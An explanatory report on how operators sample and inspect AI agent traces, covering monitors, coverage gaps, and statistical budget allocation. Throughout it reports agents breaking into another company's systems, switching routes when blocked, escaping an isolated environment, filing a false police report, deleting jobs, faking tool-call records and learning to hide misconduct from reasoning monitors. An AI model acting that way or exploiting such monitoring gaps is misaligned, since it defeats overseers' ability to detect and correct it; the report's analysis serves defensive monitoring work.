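# Inspecting a sample of AI agent traffic: dividing the budget and measuring what monitoring changes

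## What is monitored, what a check costs, and how monitoring can change the system

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It takes an action, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment, then looks at the result and chooses its next step. Companies that deploy agents monitor them by recording what they do and checking the records for mistakes and unauthorised actions. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that monitoring can prevent harm when a detection triggers an automated safeguard or brings in a human reviewer. An agent with more access can do more harm.

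Close examination is expensive, so the operator of a busy deployment can inspect only a small part of its activity. The operator has to decide which part to inspect and find out whether inspecting it has changed the system.

### From the request to the stored trace

A *session* is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the request to the last action. For example, a customer might ask a shop's agent to refund a broken kettle. The software around the model first interprets the request and sets up a workflow. The model then writes some reasoning and proposes a tool call to look up the order. After the tool returns the details, the model proposes a second call to issue the refund. Once the payment has gone through, the model writes the customer a confirmation. Logging software stores each model call and tool call as a *span*, and the spans of one session make up its *trace*.

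A *monitor* is anything that examines this activity for problems, whether a rule, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), a language model or a person. Several monitors could examine the kettle session. A rule can check the request on arrival, and a classifier can check the refund call before the payment tool executes it. After the trace is stored, a *screen* can select it for closer attention. A screen is a cheap monitor that runs on all or most traffic. A *judge*, which is an expensive monitor and usually a language model, can then read the whole session and give a verdict, and a person can read whatever the judge flags. A *defect* is a session in which the agent did what the monitoring exists to find, such as sending the money to the wrong account.

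An agent can complete a session and still produce a defective result. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers keep agents running, gives the example of a coding agent whose build process terminates normally but leaves bugs in the program. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and relied on reviewing final outputs, probably because they delegated small tasks that finished quickly. Reviewing only the final output suits a short task, such as refunding a kettle, better than a session that runs for hours.

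The contents of the trace limit what any monitor can find. OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability* reports tests in which monitors that received only tool calls and final answers performed moderately. Monitors that received only the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, did significantly better, and those with full access did better still. However, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model when it had the chain of thought and about 50% when it did not. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have misled the monitor. This single case hardly justifies leaving the reasoning out of the trace, but it gives an operator a reason to test a judge with and without it.

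Traces also have gaps. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper sceptical of monitoring, notes that agents routinely perform hundreds or thousands of actions per task, so even 99% coverage leaves gaps that compound. If each action had an independent 1% chance of going unrecorded, a session of 100 actions would have a 37% chance of a complete trace, and a session of 500 actions less than 1%. But real gaps seem to come in blocks. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR and the safety group Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because containers had reset and runs had ended early. Techniques for faking the record of a tool call affected roughly 7% of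 the transcripts they reviewed. A judge can often reach the right verdict when a trace is missing one lookup, but not when it is missing the payment.

Some misconduct extends beyond a single session. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora of Monash University lists behaviour that current monitoring is likely to miss, including slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic and coordination visible only across several agents. Counting defects by session, as the example below does, leaves these out.

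### Inline and after-the-fact checks

An *inline check* must finish before the agent's action or answer goes through. An *after-the-fact check* runs on the recorded session and does not delay the agent. In the kettle session, an inline check sits between the model's proposal and the payment tool, so it can block the payment. But the customer waits while it runs, and each false alarm blocks a legitimate refund. An after-the-fact check can take longer and use the whole trace, and the operator can run it on a sample, but it can detect a bad refund only after the money has gone.

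Large developers use both blocking safeguards and monitoring. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical AI laboratory that applies blocking classifiers to its most autonomous internal agents and has a frontier-capability model review activity offline. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also lists the two as separate measures.

Checks that run after an agent has acted can still catch problems quickly. OpenAI checks its internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In September 2026 a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case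 three minutes later. Diario TI also relays an account of an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which the company discovered 72 days later, on 28 September. A delay of 15 minutes may be short enough to contain an intruder, but it is too long to stop a refund, which takes seconds.

### Why agents strain the budget

The *inspection budget* is the money, computing time or reviewer hours available for checking in a given period. Checking agents uses it up faster than checking chatbots, partly because an agent session can run to several hundred actions, and a judge has to read them all to find out what happened.

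The judge is also expensive to run. In the laboratory described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the monitor is itself a frontier-capability model, in some deployments at maximum reasoning effort. If the judge is the same class of model as the agent, reads everything the agent read and then reasons at length, it can cost nearly as much as the agent. Often it will cost less, because an agent rereads its growing record at every step and a judge may need to read it only once. A judge that investigates loses this advantage. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the second monitoring stage after the initial screen is an "investigative agent", which can go through the watched agent's whole history and run its own code.

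Investigations after an incident cost far more than routine checks and give an idea of the upper end of monitoring costs. METR and Redwood's analysis of the Hugging Face break-in covered roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, and Charnock and colleagues put its cost at about $400,000 in model usage. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's later review of recorded agent activity costs more than $500,000 a day.

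Sessions differ in risk as well as length, and risky ones are becoming more common. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report that the share of tools used by agents that act directly, by editing files, running code or executing transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. They complain that companies currently decide what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk.

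Alerts also take up the time of the people who review them. Diario TI reports that Google DeepMind found most of the events its prototype monitor flagged were cases where the agent had misunderstood or been overzealous. At OpenAI, false alarms are frequent enough that only alerts from frontier training runs can go to staff at any hour. Staff get alerts from most other traffic during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts for internal coding traffic.

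### A running example

The calculations use an invented company whose agents complete 100,000 sessions a day. These sessions fall into three *classes*, groups of sessions with similar risk and checking cost (statisticians call them strata). In this example, a check is a judge reading one session after it ends.

| Class | Sessions a day | Defect rate | Defects a day | Cost of a check | Cost of checking all |
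|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read-only lookups | 90,000 | 0.1% | 90 | $0.02 | $1,800 |
| B: file edits | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | $0.05 | $450 |
| C: payments | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | $0.10 | $100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 0.23% | 230 | | $2,350 |

The company has $200 a day for inspection, about 8.5% of what it would cost to check everything. Payments account for 1% of sessions and 22% of defects. Lookups account for 90% of sessions and 39% of defects, with one defect in every thousand lookup sessions.

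For simplicity, the example assumes that every session in a class costs the same to check and that a check finds any defect in the session it covers. It also assumes that the company knows its defect rates, which a real operator would have to estimate from earlier inspections. Finally, it assumes that all defects are equally serious, although a wrong payment will usually do more damage than a wrong lookup.

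### Four ways monitoring can change the system

Monitoring can change a deployed system by using resources that the agents also need. Writing spans takes processor time and network capacity, and a judge that shares model servers with the agents competes with them at busy hours. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations, which at first added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by giving all traffic a light check and only suspicious traffic a more compute-intensive one. Those figures measure computation, and whether customers wait longer depends on spare capacity. Competition for resources also affects sessions that nobody inspects, because they run on the same machines.

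Inline checks affect the system more directly because they delay or block actions. A blocked agent may try another way to complete its task. The Indian Express describes an OpenAI agent that was summarising public data on medical spending. When it was refused access to an Australian government website by one route, it tried another. An access restriction blocked that agent, but a monitor that blocks an action could have the same effect, and the session would then go differently than it would have without monitoring.

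The agent may also notice that it is being monitored. Its instructions may mention the monitoring, a refusal may reveal it, or the agent may find the logging software in its working environment. It might then act more carefully or hide what it does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats attempts by monitored models to get around monitoring as a recognised category of event. This shows that some agents react to monitoring, but not how often. Experiments on how agents respond to monitoring have produced mixed and sometimes surprising results.

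The slowest way monitoring can change the system is through training. If a developer lowers a model's reward whenever its chain of thought reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the misconduct and continue it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has observed this in earlier work, so when a training sample triggers a monitor, the company leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample. Developers can also penalize revealing reasoning by accident. Charnock and colleagues mention a technical error at Anthropic that made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such an effect appears in the next version of the model, so comparing today's monitored and unmonitored sessions would miss it.

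Any such change, whether in speed, task success or behaviour, is commonly called an *observer effect*. The term comes from physics, where taking a measurement can disturb what is being measured, as when a pressure gauge lets a little air out of a tyre. An observer effect differs from a model's ability to recognise a test, though the two are easily confused. If a tester sends the shop's agent a fake refund request and the model recognises the fake and behaves unusually well, the test misrepresents how the agent treats customers, but no customer's session has changed. An observer effect changes the real sessions, and the trace may accurately record a session that would have gone differently without monitoring. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also separates the two subjects, covering awareness of evaluations under its static tests and the monitoring of internal deployment under another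 heading. The two can still overlap, since an agent that notices a monitor may conclude that it is in a test.

### What developers disclose

Most public information about monitoring concerns the agents that AI companies use for their own research and engineering. The research organisation GovAI reviewed this information in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026). The review covers after-the-fact checks, in which a model reads transcripts and passes suspicious ones to human reviewers. GovAI found published information from only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take.

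GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge from the published results how well either system works. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged the synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person reads it. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only the obvious cases.

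GovAI makes five recommendations, the first of which is that companies state what fraction of model outputs they monitor for each type of deployment. It also recommends that they report what fraction of synthetic attacks reaches human review, what fraction of those the reviewers escalate, and how much time passes between an attack and its detection. The fifth recommendation is that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the detection figures mean little.

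The running example shows why GovAI wants the monitored fraction broken down by deployment type. If the company spent its $200 checking 10,000 lookups, it could report that it monitors 10% of its sessions, and it would expect to find 10 defects. Checking every payment would cover only 1% of sessions, but it would cost $100 and the company would expect to find 50 defects.

A monitoring coverage figure is hard to interpret without a stated denominator, as OpenAI's figures show. According to Charnock and colleagues, the company reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the Hugging Face break-in began. (Five of the paper's eight authors work at GovAI, so its agreement with the review is not independent support.) Diario TI reports that METR and Redwood later found that around 10% of the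 internal coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. The two percentages may refer to different periods and count different things.

Disclosure has improved since. By late October 2026, OpenAI said it monitored every reinforcement learning training run, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind has published a plan that would measure monitoring by coverage, detection and response time. It says its prototype has reviewed about a million coding tasks, though Diario TI found no published outside review of the system. Outside checks of such statements are only beginning. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) puts coverage first among six claims that independent evaluators working inside a developer should test.

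Anthropic says monitors cover most of its high-risk internal use, but it gives no overall percentage. It reviews some traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic. At that rate, the company in the example would inspect 200 of its 100,000 daily sessions and find a defect about every other day.

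## Choosing what to sample, when to choose it, and how large a random sample must be

The company in the example can afford to check about 8.5% of its traffic. It first has to decide whether to sample single spans, whole sessions or user accounts, and whether to choose them before a session runs or after it ends. These decisions determine what a judge can inspect. The sample size determines how much the company can conclude when the judge finds nothing.

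### Spans, sessions and accounts

A random draw of spans reaches the most sessions. If the company drew 1% of all spans, a session with 200 spans would have an 87% chance of contributing at least one. But a single span seldom reveals a defect. The refund call in the kettle session looks correct until someone compares the account it pays with the account in the order lookup. A 1% draw would include both the refund call and the order lookup in only one such session in 10,000.

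The problem is smaller for agents than for ordinary software, because the input to a model call usually repeats the session up to that point. Anthropic runs two after-the-fact monitors on its internal traffic, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. One reads only the model's output, while the other also reads the input. The second monitor gets nearly the whole history from a call late in a session but very little from an early one, and it never gets what the agent did after the call.

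Sampling whole sessions lets the judge see the request, the steps and the outcome together, which is why the running example counts sessions. It works less well when misconduct is spread over several sessions. Suppose a fraud consists of ten refund requests, each plausible, made by one customer in separate sessions. Sampling 1% of sessions gives the company a 0.4% chance of drawing two or more of the ten, while sampling 1% of accounts and reading everything in them gives it a 1% chance of seeing all ten together.

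ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen people use customers' compromised accounts or keys to attack those customers' own systems, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Partly for this reason, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who were promised that Anthropic would keep no data may object.

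Sampling by account has other drawbacks. It concentrates the checks on a few customers, which can make it harder to measure a defect that affects everyone slightly. It also misses coordination between accounts. Some agents, such as those that run overnight maintenance, have no customer account, but an operator could group their sessions by the key or machine they use.

### Choosing at the start or at the end

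Most methods for sampling traces come from microservices, applications built from many small programs that call one another. Head-based sampling decides whether to keep a request's trace when the request starts, while tail-based sampling decides after it finishes. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a uniform random draw at a fixed rate, such as 5%, as a common form of head-based sampling.

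Head-based sampling stores little because the software keeps only the traces it chooses, but the rest are lost permanently. *Sampling Strategies*, part of the monitoring company Sentry's documentation, explains that Sentry's software decides whether to keep a trace at its first span, and every later span inherits that decision. If the software drops the first span of an agent run, it also drops every model call and tool call in the run.

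The decision also comes before anyone knows what the agent will do. Sentry's software can apply a higher rate to certain web addresses, such as the one that serves a chat agent, but nobody can tell from the address whether a chat will end in a payment. A customer who starts by asking where their kettle is may end up getting a refund. In the running example, the company could reliably sort sessions into lookups, file edits and payments only after the sessions had finished.

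Tail-based sampling solves this problem by holding every trace until its session ends. If the company's sessions last ten minutes on average, it has to hold about 700 unfinished traces at any moment. Choosing once a day would require holding 100,000 traces, and choosing accounts by their last 30 days would require holding three million. The company also has to set a deadline for sessions that stay open for hours, and a defect may happen after the deadline. Tail-based sampling doesn't reduce the work of recording either, because the agents' software still has to write every span.

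Storing every trace can be impractical for the largest systems. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes of trace data a day for Alibaba's shopping platform. Most agent deployments are far smaller, and Sentry recommends recording every agent run, arguing that the model calls cost orders of magnitude more than the trace events they produce. Sentry has a commercial interest in this advice, but its argument seems sound for storage. The argument doesn't apply to inspection, because a judge that reads the traces makes expensive model calls of its own. An operator can therefore keep all its traces for a while and send only a sample to the judge.

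A sampler with access to finished traces can do more than draw at random. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that traffic is uneven. In Train-Ticket, a test application that imitates a railway booking site, 24.3% of the paths (distinct sequences of operations) accounted for 82.3% of the traces. On average, a common path had about 14 times as many traces as an uncommon one, so a random sample would consist mostly of near-duplicates.

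The sampler, Gleaner, breaks each trace into pairs of neighbouring events, such as the start of a span and the error message that follows it. It treats traces with the same set of pairs as the same pattern, and measures how similar other traces are by the share of pairs they have in common. It also gives each trace an anomaly score, with 5 points for a failed span, 2 for an error message, 1 for a warning and extra points if the request was unusually slow. Gleaner then divides its quota among the application's entry points, gives more to those that have set off an alarm, and selects traces that are anomalous and unlike one another.

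This took 0.74 milliseconds per trace. Yang and colleagues tested it on 161 injected faults. At a sampling rate of 1%, tools that look for a fault's cause were 42% to 107% more accurate with its samples than with those of the next-best sampler. They were also more accurate than when they had all the traces, perhaps because the samples contained fewer healthy traces to obscure the faults.

The result may not hold for agents. Injected faults tend to cause errors or delays, whereas a refund to the wrong account can finish on time without an error. Gleaner also strips changing values, such as account numbers, from log messages to recognise recurring ones, so the wrong refund could have the same pattern as thousands of correct ones. Choosing sessions by warning signs can find only the defects that produce them, and an operator needs a random sample to estimate how many do not.

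Discarding ordinary traces also causes problems, because engineers need them for comparison with faulty ones. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 27.17% of engineers' queries failed because the sampler had discarded the trace they wanted, often a normal one. Their own method, Autoscope, keeps part of every trace. It analyses the application's source code to find operations that always occur together, then stores one span from each group so that engineers can infer the others. On two open-source applications, it reduced trace size by 81.2% and kept 98.1% of the faulty spans.

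Autoscope's inference depends on the code determining which call comes next. In an agent, the model chooses the next call, so a record of an order lookup does not imply that a refund followed. The method could still compress the fixed parts of a session, such as the payment tool's internal steps. An operator would have to choose what to drop from the rest, perhaps keeping every tool call with its arguments and discarding the long documents the tools returned.

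### The chance of catching a defect

Suppose the company draws sessions at random at a sampling rate *r*, and *m* of the day's sessions are defective. The draw misses any one of them with probability 1 − *r*. If the draws are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − *r*)^*m*, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*

If the company inspects a fraction *r* of traffic at random and there are *m* defects, it has at least a 95% chance of catching one when (1 − *r*)^*m* is no more than 0.05. This requires *m* to be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*), which is close to 3/*r* for small rates. At a rate of 5%, there must be 59 defects, and at 0.2%, about 1,500. To have a 95% chance of catching a single defect, the company would have to inspect 95% of everything. When classes of traffic have different rates, the company calculates the chance of missing every defect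 in each class and multiplies these to get the chance of missing them all.

These numbers can vary widely within one company, as Anthropic's rates show. The table gives the rates that ai.rud.is took from the August 2026 risk report. The last column applies the formula to these rates, counting each problematic output or tool call as one defect and assuming the monitor recognises every defect it reads.

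| Internal traffic | The monitor reads | Sampling rate | Defects needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | output only | all | 1 |
| Tool calls with real consequences, from common coding-agent software | input and output | 25% | 11 |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | output only | 5% | 59 |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | input and output | 0.2% | 1,497 |
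| Everything else | input and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently | 14,978 |

The cybersecurity incidents that Diario TI described belong in the 0.2% row. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar mentions three incidents and 141,006 runs that the company reviewed. If these are the same incidents and Anthropic had sampled whole runs at that rate, it would have read about 280 runs and had a 0.6% chance of including at least one of the three incidents.

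The chance would have been better if Anthropic drew single calls, because one incident can contain many. With 100 revealing calls in each incident, the chance would have been 45%, still less than even. The monitor probably never received the incidents, so its failure to find them is weak evidence of how good it was.

Anthropic has since extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its 31 August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Coverage can mean reading all of that traffic or sampling it at a low rate, so the table may be slightly or badly out of date.

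### When the checks find nothing

If an operator checks *n* random sessions and finds no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no defects in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives this bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the true rate were any higher, the operator would find no defects less than 5% of the time.

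Suppose the example company checks 200 sessions a day, which is 0.2% of its traffic. If it finds no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate is 3/200, or 1.5%, so the day could still have contained up to about 1,500 defective sessions. The actual number is 230, and at that rate 63% of days would produce a sample with no defects, which a manager could mistake for good news.

If the company instead spent all of its $200 on a uniform random sample, it could check about 8,500 sessions a day. It would expect to find about 20 defects, so it would not get the defect-free sample needed for a bound of 0.035%, or 35 defective sessions.

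The bound on the defect rate depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of traffic they cover. To show that fewer than one session in a thousand is defective, an operator needs about 3,000 checks that find no defects, whether it runs 100,000 sessions a day or ten million. The bound on the number of defects does depend on the share checked. If a 0.2% sample of ten million sessions (20,000 sessions) contains no defects, the defect rate is below 0.015%, but this still allows 1,500 defects. A small sample is therefore enough for operators who mainly want to track an agent's quality, but not for those worried about a handful of disasters.

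A bound for the whole traffic can also hide problems in a dangerous class of sessions. A uniform sample of 200 sessions would contain about 180 lookups, 18 file edits and two payments, and finding no problems in two payments provides almost no evidence about the other 998.

Clean results accumulate over time as long as the system stays the same. At 200 checks a day, 30 clean days give 6,000 checks and lower the bound to 0.05%. But if the company replaces the model on day 15, only the later checks count as direct evidence about the new one.

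### Clustered defects and imperfect judges

The formulas assume that each check gives independent information. If the company samples 5% of the day's sessions, drawing them one at a time from all traffic, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 defects, whether they came from 60 customers or from three. Clustering matters when the company samples accounts instead. If three accounts produced all 60 defects and it samples 5% of accounts, its chance falls to 14%, because the sample must include at least one of those three accounts.

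The same problem raises the upper bound. Suppose the 8,500 clean sessions came from 850 accounts with ten sessions each. If an account's sessions are always all good or all defective, the company has made only 850 independent checks, and the bound rises from 0.035% to 0.35%. Real accounts fall between this extreme and full independence. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of checks by the design effect, 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of sessions per account and ρ is the correlation between sessions in the same account. With ten sessions per account and a correlation of 0.1, the 8,500 checks are equivalent to about 4,500 independent ones.

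Defects also cluster in time. A faulty update might make the agent misread refund requests for one afternoon. A sample of any size taken on other days would miss those errors.

An imperfect judge makes the sample effectively smaller. If the judge recognises a defect with probability *s*, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *rs*)^*m*, and the upper bound after *n* clean checks becomes about 3/(*ns*). A judge that recognises half of all defects roughly doubles the sample size needed for 95% certainty, from 59 to 119 at a defect rate of 5% and from about 1,500 to about 3,000 at 0.2%.

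The value of *s* must account for every step from drawing the sample to the final verdict. At Anthropic, a further stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is. If a monitor flagged 80% of defects, the filter kept 80% of those and the reviewers recognised 80% of what reached them, the system would catch only 51% of the defects it sampled.

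Reviewers cannot estimate *s* from ordinary results, because those results don't show which defects the judge missed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic. Synthetic attacks give an estimate, but only for defects that resemble them. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs. If that review had a 75% chance of recognising each incident, finding three would suggest four incidents in total.

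An average value of *s* can also hide a kind of misbehaviour that the judge never detects. A judge might recognise every unauthorised payment but miss all tampering with files, and score 50% on a test with equal numbers of both. For the tampering, *s* is zero, so the company could run the judge on every session without finding a case. A larger sample helps with random misses, but finding cases the judge consistently misses requires a different monitor or a person reading some sessions that the judge has passed.

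### Traffic outside the pool

These calculations apply only to the pool of traffic from which the operator draws its sample. If the pool contains 80% of sessions and defects are equally common inside and outside it, sampling 5% of the pool covers 4% of all sessions, and 74 defects must occur for the operator to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one. But defects may well not be equally common, because sessions often fall outside the pool when they run on old software or under special arrangements, which can make them riskier. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an agent outside the monitored traffic deleted a large number of computing jobs, and the company found out because the jobs were missing.

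A random sample, however large, supports conclusions only about the pool it was drawn from. For a pilot programme with outside researchers, Anthropic drew samples of about 250,000 conversations for each research partner to study how people use its models. If someone searched a sample of that size for some defect and found no cases, the upper bound on the defect's rate would be about 0.0012%. That bound would apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans during a fixed period in April and May 2026. Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, and API customers include companies that build their own agents.

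In October 2026 the broadcaster CNA reported METR's estimate that OpenAI's monitoring pool took in only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic of agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, and the assessment covered the system up to 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An operator can make a similar estimate by comparing its stored traces with a count from a separate source, such as billing records for its model calls. If the bills show 100,000 sessions and the operator has stored traces for only 90,000, it should find the other 10,000 before it pays for a higher sampling rate.

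## Deciding what the budget is for and dividing it among classes of traffic

A company may inspect its agents' sessions to learn how often they go wrong, for example to compare this month with last month. Or it may want to find the particular sessions that went wrong, so it can recover the money or restore the file. These aims require different samples. In the running example, the best sample for estimating the number of defects consists mostly of lookups, while the best sample for catching defects contains none.

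### Estimating the defect rate

Suppose the company draws *n* sessions at random from a class of *N* and uses the share with defects to estimate the number of defects in the whole class. The variance of this estimate, its average squared error, is *N*²σ²/*n*, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across sessions. For a yes-or-no outcome with defect rate *p*, σ equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.032 for lookups, 0.099 for file edits and 0.218 for payments. The variance of the estimated total is the sum of the variances of the three classes.

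If a check costs *c*, one more dollar buys 1/*c* checks and lowers the variance by about *N*²σ²/(*n*²*c*). Whenever a dollar lowers the variance more in one class than in another, the company can improve its estimate by moving money between them. It reaches the best division when a dollar has the same effect everywhere, which happens when

*n* is proportional to *N*σ/√*c*

Jerzy Neyman published the rule for equal costs, known as Neyman allocation, in 1934. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026), a paper on approximate answers to database queries, derives the version with unequal costs. It minimises the cost for a fixed precision, which leads to the same rule.

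With $200 a day, the company should use Neyman allocation and check about 5,990 lookups, 1,190 file edits and 205 payments. Sampling every class at the same rate would mean checking 7,660 lookups, 766 file edits and 85 payments. Neyman allocation lowers the variance of the estimated total by about 15%, which reduces its standard error from 51.6 defects to 47.5. Getting the same precision with equal-rate sampling would cost about $236 a day.

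The gain is modest because differences in cost partly offset differences in variability. The standard deviation for payments is seven times that for lookups, but a payment costs five times as much to check. The company divides each standard deviation by the square root of the cost, so it samples payments at only three times the rate of lookups.

To apply the rule, an operator needs the defect rates that it is trying to estimate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, call Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models for this reason. This seems too pessimistic for a company that inspects sessions every day and can start from last week's results. Bad guesses also do little harm, because when a defect rate is small, σ grows only with its square root. If the company believed that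 defects in lookups were four times as common as they are, its variance would be 12% above the minimum and still below the variance from sampling every class at an equal rate. Methods that learn the rates during operation can correct such errors.

The formula can also call for a sample larger than the class itself. *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016), a paper on survey methods, notes that this happens often, and almost always in business statistics. With a budget of $1,200, the formula would have the example company check 1,232 payments when only 1,000 exist. The company should then check every payment and divide the rest of the money between the other classes by the same rule. Exact solvers handle such limits automatically.

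### Catching defects

To catch as many defects as possible, the company only needs to know how many it can expect to find per dollar in each class, which is the defect rate divided by the cost of a check. This is 0.05 for lookups, 0.2 for file edits and 0.5 for payments. Every check within a class has the same expected yield, so the company should check every session in the class with the highest yield before moving to the next. After checking every payment, it has $100 left for 2,000 file edits, where it can expect to find 20 defects in addition to the 50 in payments.

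That makes 70 defects a day, against about 20 at an equal rate and 28 with Neyman allocation, but the company checks no lookups. Suppose an update makes the agent show customers each other's orders in 2% of lookups. The company would now have 1,800 defective lookups a day, and checking lookups would find one defect per dollar, twice the yield of checking payments. Without data from lookups, the company would not know this and would keep checking payments.

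The company can prevent this by setting a *floor*, a minimum sampling rate for every class. With a floor of 1%, it checks 900 lookups for $18 and has $82 left for file edits after checking all the payments. It finds about 67 defects a day, about three fewer than without the floor. After the faulty update, it would expect to find 18 defective lookups on the first day instead of one.

| Division of the $200 | Lookups checked | File edits checked | Payments checked | Defects found | Standard error of the estimated total |
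|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rate | 7,660 | 766 | 85 | 20 | 51.6 |
| Neyman allocation | 5,990 | 1,190 | 205 | 28 | 47.5 |
| Most defects per dollar | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 70 | no estimate for lookups |
| Most defects per dollar, 1% floor | 900 | 1,640 | 1,000 | 67 | 97.4 |

(The standard errors ignore the small gain in precision from sampling a finite class, except that a class checked in full adds no error.)

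With the floor, the company's daily estimate is about half as precise as with Neyman allocation, and nearly all of the error comes from lookups. Over a month, however, the floor provides 27,000 lookup checks, enough to measure the rate to within about 0.04 percentage points if it stays at 0.1%. A 1% floor is therefore enough to track a slow trend in lookups and to detect a large jump within a day, but detecting a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would take much longer.

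An operator that cares about some defects more than others can multiply each yield by the harm a defect does. In the example, the company should move money from file edits to lookups only if a defective lookup does more than four times the harm of a defective file edit. A lookup that leaks medical records could easily do that much harm.

### Weighting an uneven sample

When sampling rates differ, the raw share of defects in the sample is a poor estimate of the overall defect rate. Suppose the company uses the 1% floor and finds one defective lookup, 16 defective file edits and 50 defective payments. That is 67 defects in 3,540 checks, or 1.9%, which is eight times the true rate.

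To correct this, the company counts each defect it finds as 1 divided by the probability of sampling that session. A defective lookup had a 1% chance of selection, so it counts as 100. A defective file edit had an 18.2% chance, so it counts as about 5.5. A defective payment was certain to be selected, so it counts as one. The estimate is 100 + 88 + 50 = 238 defects, close to the true 230. This method is called inverse-probability weighting, or the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. The estimate is right on average because a defective session with a 1% chance of selection adds 100 to the total 1% of the time and nothing otherwise, which averages to one.

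*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the estimate is unbiased for any division of the budget that gives every class at least one check. Weighting cannot correct for a class that is never sampled. The operator also needs to record each session's sampling probability at the time of the draw, because it cannot reconstruct the weights later if the rates have changed.

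An unbiased estimate can still be far off on a particular day. The company would estimate 138 defects if it happened to find no defective lookups, and 338 if it found two.

### Sampling suspicious sessions more often

Classes are a rough guide to risk, and an operator may have a score that ranks the sessions within each class. *Importance sampling* draws high-scoring sessions more often, then weights each sampled session by *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability of being drawn under plain random sampling and *q* is its probability under the sampling used.

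Suppose a score marks 9,000 of the 90,000 lookups as suspicious, and these contain 72 of the 90 defects. If the company splits its 900 lookup checks equally between suspicious and ordinary lookups, the standard error falls from 95 defects without the score to 68 with it. But if the company relies too heavily on the score, and uses 810 checks on suspicious lookups and only 90 on ordinary ones, the standard error rises to 130, which is worse than having no score. Each defect found among the ordinary lookups then counts as 900, so the estimate depends mostly on whether the checks happen to find one.

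Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, both at Amazon, tried to limit this danger by combining importance sampling with classes. Their design gives each class checks in proportion to its size. Within each class, it draws items with probability proportional to a risk score raised to a power. The power is usually below one, which makes the probabilities more even. The score comes from the deployed classifier and can be, for example, the classifier's uncertainty about its answer.

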